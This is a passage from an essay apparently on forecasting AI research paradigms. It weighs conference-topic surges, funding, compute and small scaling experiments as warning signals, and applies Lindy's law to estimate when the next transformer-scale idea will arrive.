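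A topic can grow as expected without meeting the definition of a surge. Reasoning, for example, could reach the projected 500 papers a year and still fall well short, so anyone scoring these flags should settle on the definition now. If the past record holds, about 34 of the 126 flagged topics will surge by 2028, and that share should again be several times higher than among unflagged topics. The 2026 conference programmes already allow a first check of these forecasts.

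A forecaster also has to decide in advance which labels to merge and whether to score paper counts or shares. Merging matters because the rule treats "agent", "agents" and "LLM agents" as separate topics. Labels also explain how reasoning, a subject about as old as AI, can appear to be a new topic with no papers in 2023. The choice between counts and shares matters because the conferences grew by about 30% a year from 2017 to 2025. At that pace, a topic that only keeps its share will have more than twice as many papers by 2028, so a tripled share would be a much better sign of a real surge than a tripled count.

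Most of the flagged topics are branches of work on language models. Even state space models, the clearest alternative to the transformer among them, mostly belong to deep learning. The list is a reasonable guide to what most researchers will work on next, but it is little help in predicting what might surprise them.

### Signals outside the literature

The Olympiad gold came from an experimental model inside a company, and no one could have predicted it from conference programmes. Byrnes expects his new paradigm to be visible early on, as small demonstrations that researchers post on preprint servers and code-sharing sites. Its last stage would be much harder to see, because a method that needs little computing power doesn't need investors, so its developers would have little reason to release a product before superintelligence. Public evidence would therefore be scarcest just before superintelligence,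 when it would matter most.

Funding is one of the few other signals. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 blog post, reports that Yann LeCun has bet $1.03 billion on the view that autoregressive language models are fundamentally wrong. Early in the 2021 exchange, Christiano guessed that a year's spending on all the relevant technologies was perhaps $1 billion, so a single bet on an alternative is now about that large. A forecaster could list the laboratories whose main method isn't a language model and track their share of the money AI companies raise. Investors' beliefs are weak evidence that a method works, but their money also buys staff and training runs, which should raise its chances. By Christiano's principle, an approach with a billion dollars behind it has less room for sudden improvement than one that nobody has funded.

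The computing power used by each approach would be a better signal, but nobody appears to publish it. The useful figure would be the ratio of an approach's largest training run to the largest run of any kind. In the example of methods A and B, an approach that has never had more than 100 units, in a field that uses a million, has the most room for a jump. Companies disclose little about their runs, so the figure would be rough. It would also miss a method that needs only one GPU. Tracking computing power helps most if Christiano is right that progress takes heavy spending, and least if Byrnes is right.

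Small experiments can partly replace the missing figures, and running them is like tracking rocket speeds before 1957. Runs of A and B at 1, 10 and 100 units take little compute and already show that B's error falls faster. Extending both lines puts the crossover near 2,800 units, but that is 28 times the largest run, and either line may bend before then. Real methods also differ in how their error falls with scale. Byrnes mentions scaling-law work from 2020 in which an older recurrent design and the transformer followed different curves. A university group could run such comparisons every year for dozens of neglected methods, and a steep line would be a far more direct warning than a rising number of papers.

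### Unforeseen ideas in timeline forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people have to allow for ideas that nobody has had yet. Byrnes explains the main difference between these forecasts with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In forecasts built on language models, he says, the difficulty rises steeply, but effort rises faster because AI systems take over the research. The scenario *AI 2027* works this way, and by his reading it puts millions of person-years into the gap that he thinks will take 30 person-years at most. In such forecasts, unforeseen ideas are part of what the extra effort produces. In Byrnes's own forecast, a single idea makes the difficulty collapse, so there is no earlier build-up of effort to give warning.

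Astral Codex Ten estimates when the next unforeseen idea will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another x years is t/(t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for the next idea of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an idea as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of arrival within about five. The essay concludes that even people who think language models will fall short can't rule out human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

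That is a sensible guard against false confidence, but the forecast depends largely on which milestone one chooses, and so on how big an idea one thinks is missing. The essay also lists long reasoning before an answer, which dates from 2024. By the same formula, the next advance of that kind has a 25% chance of arriving within eight months. An advance on the scale of the multi-layer network of 1967 has a 25% chance of arriving within about 20 years.

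The law also ignores how researchers divide their work, so it gives the same odds to a field with 20 live alternatives as to a field with none. Astral Codex Ten argues that new ideas get harder to find but that the growing number of researchers makes up for it, which would keep the intervals roughly constant. That holds only if the extra researchers, or the AI systems that join them, explore new approaches. If nearly all of them work on language models, their number is a poor guide to how soon someone will find the next paradigm.
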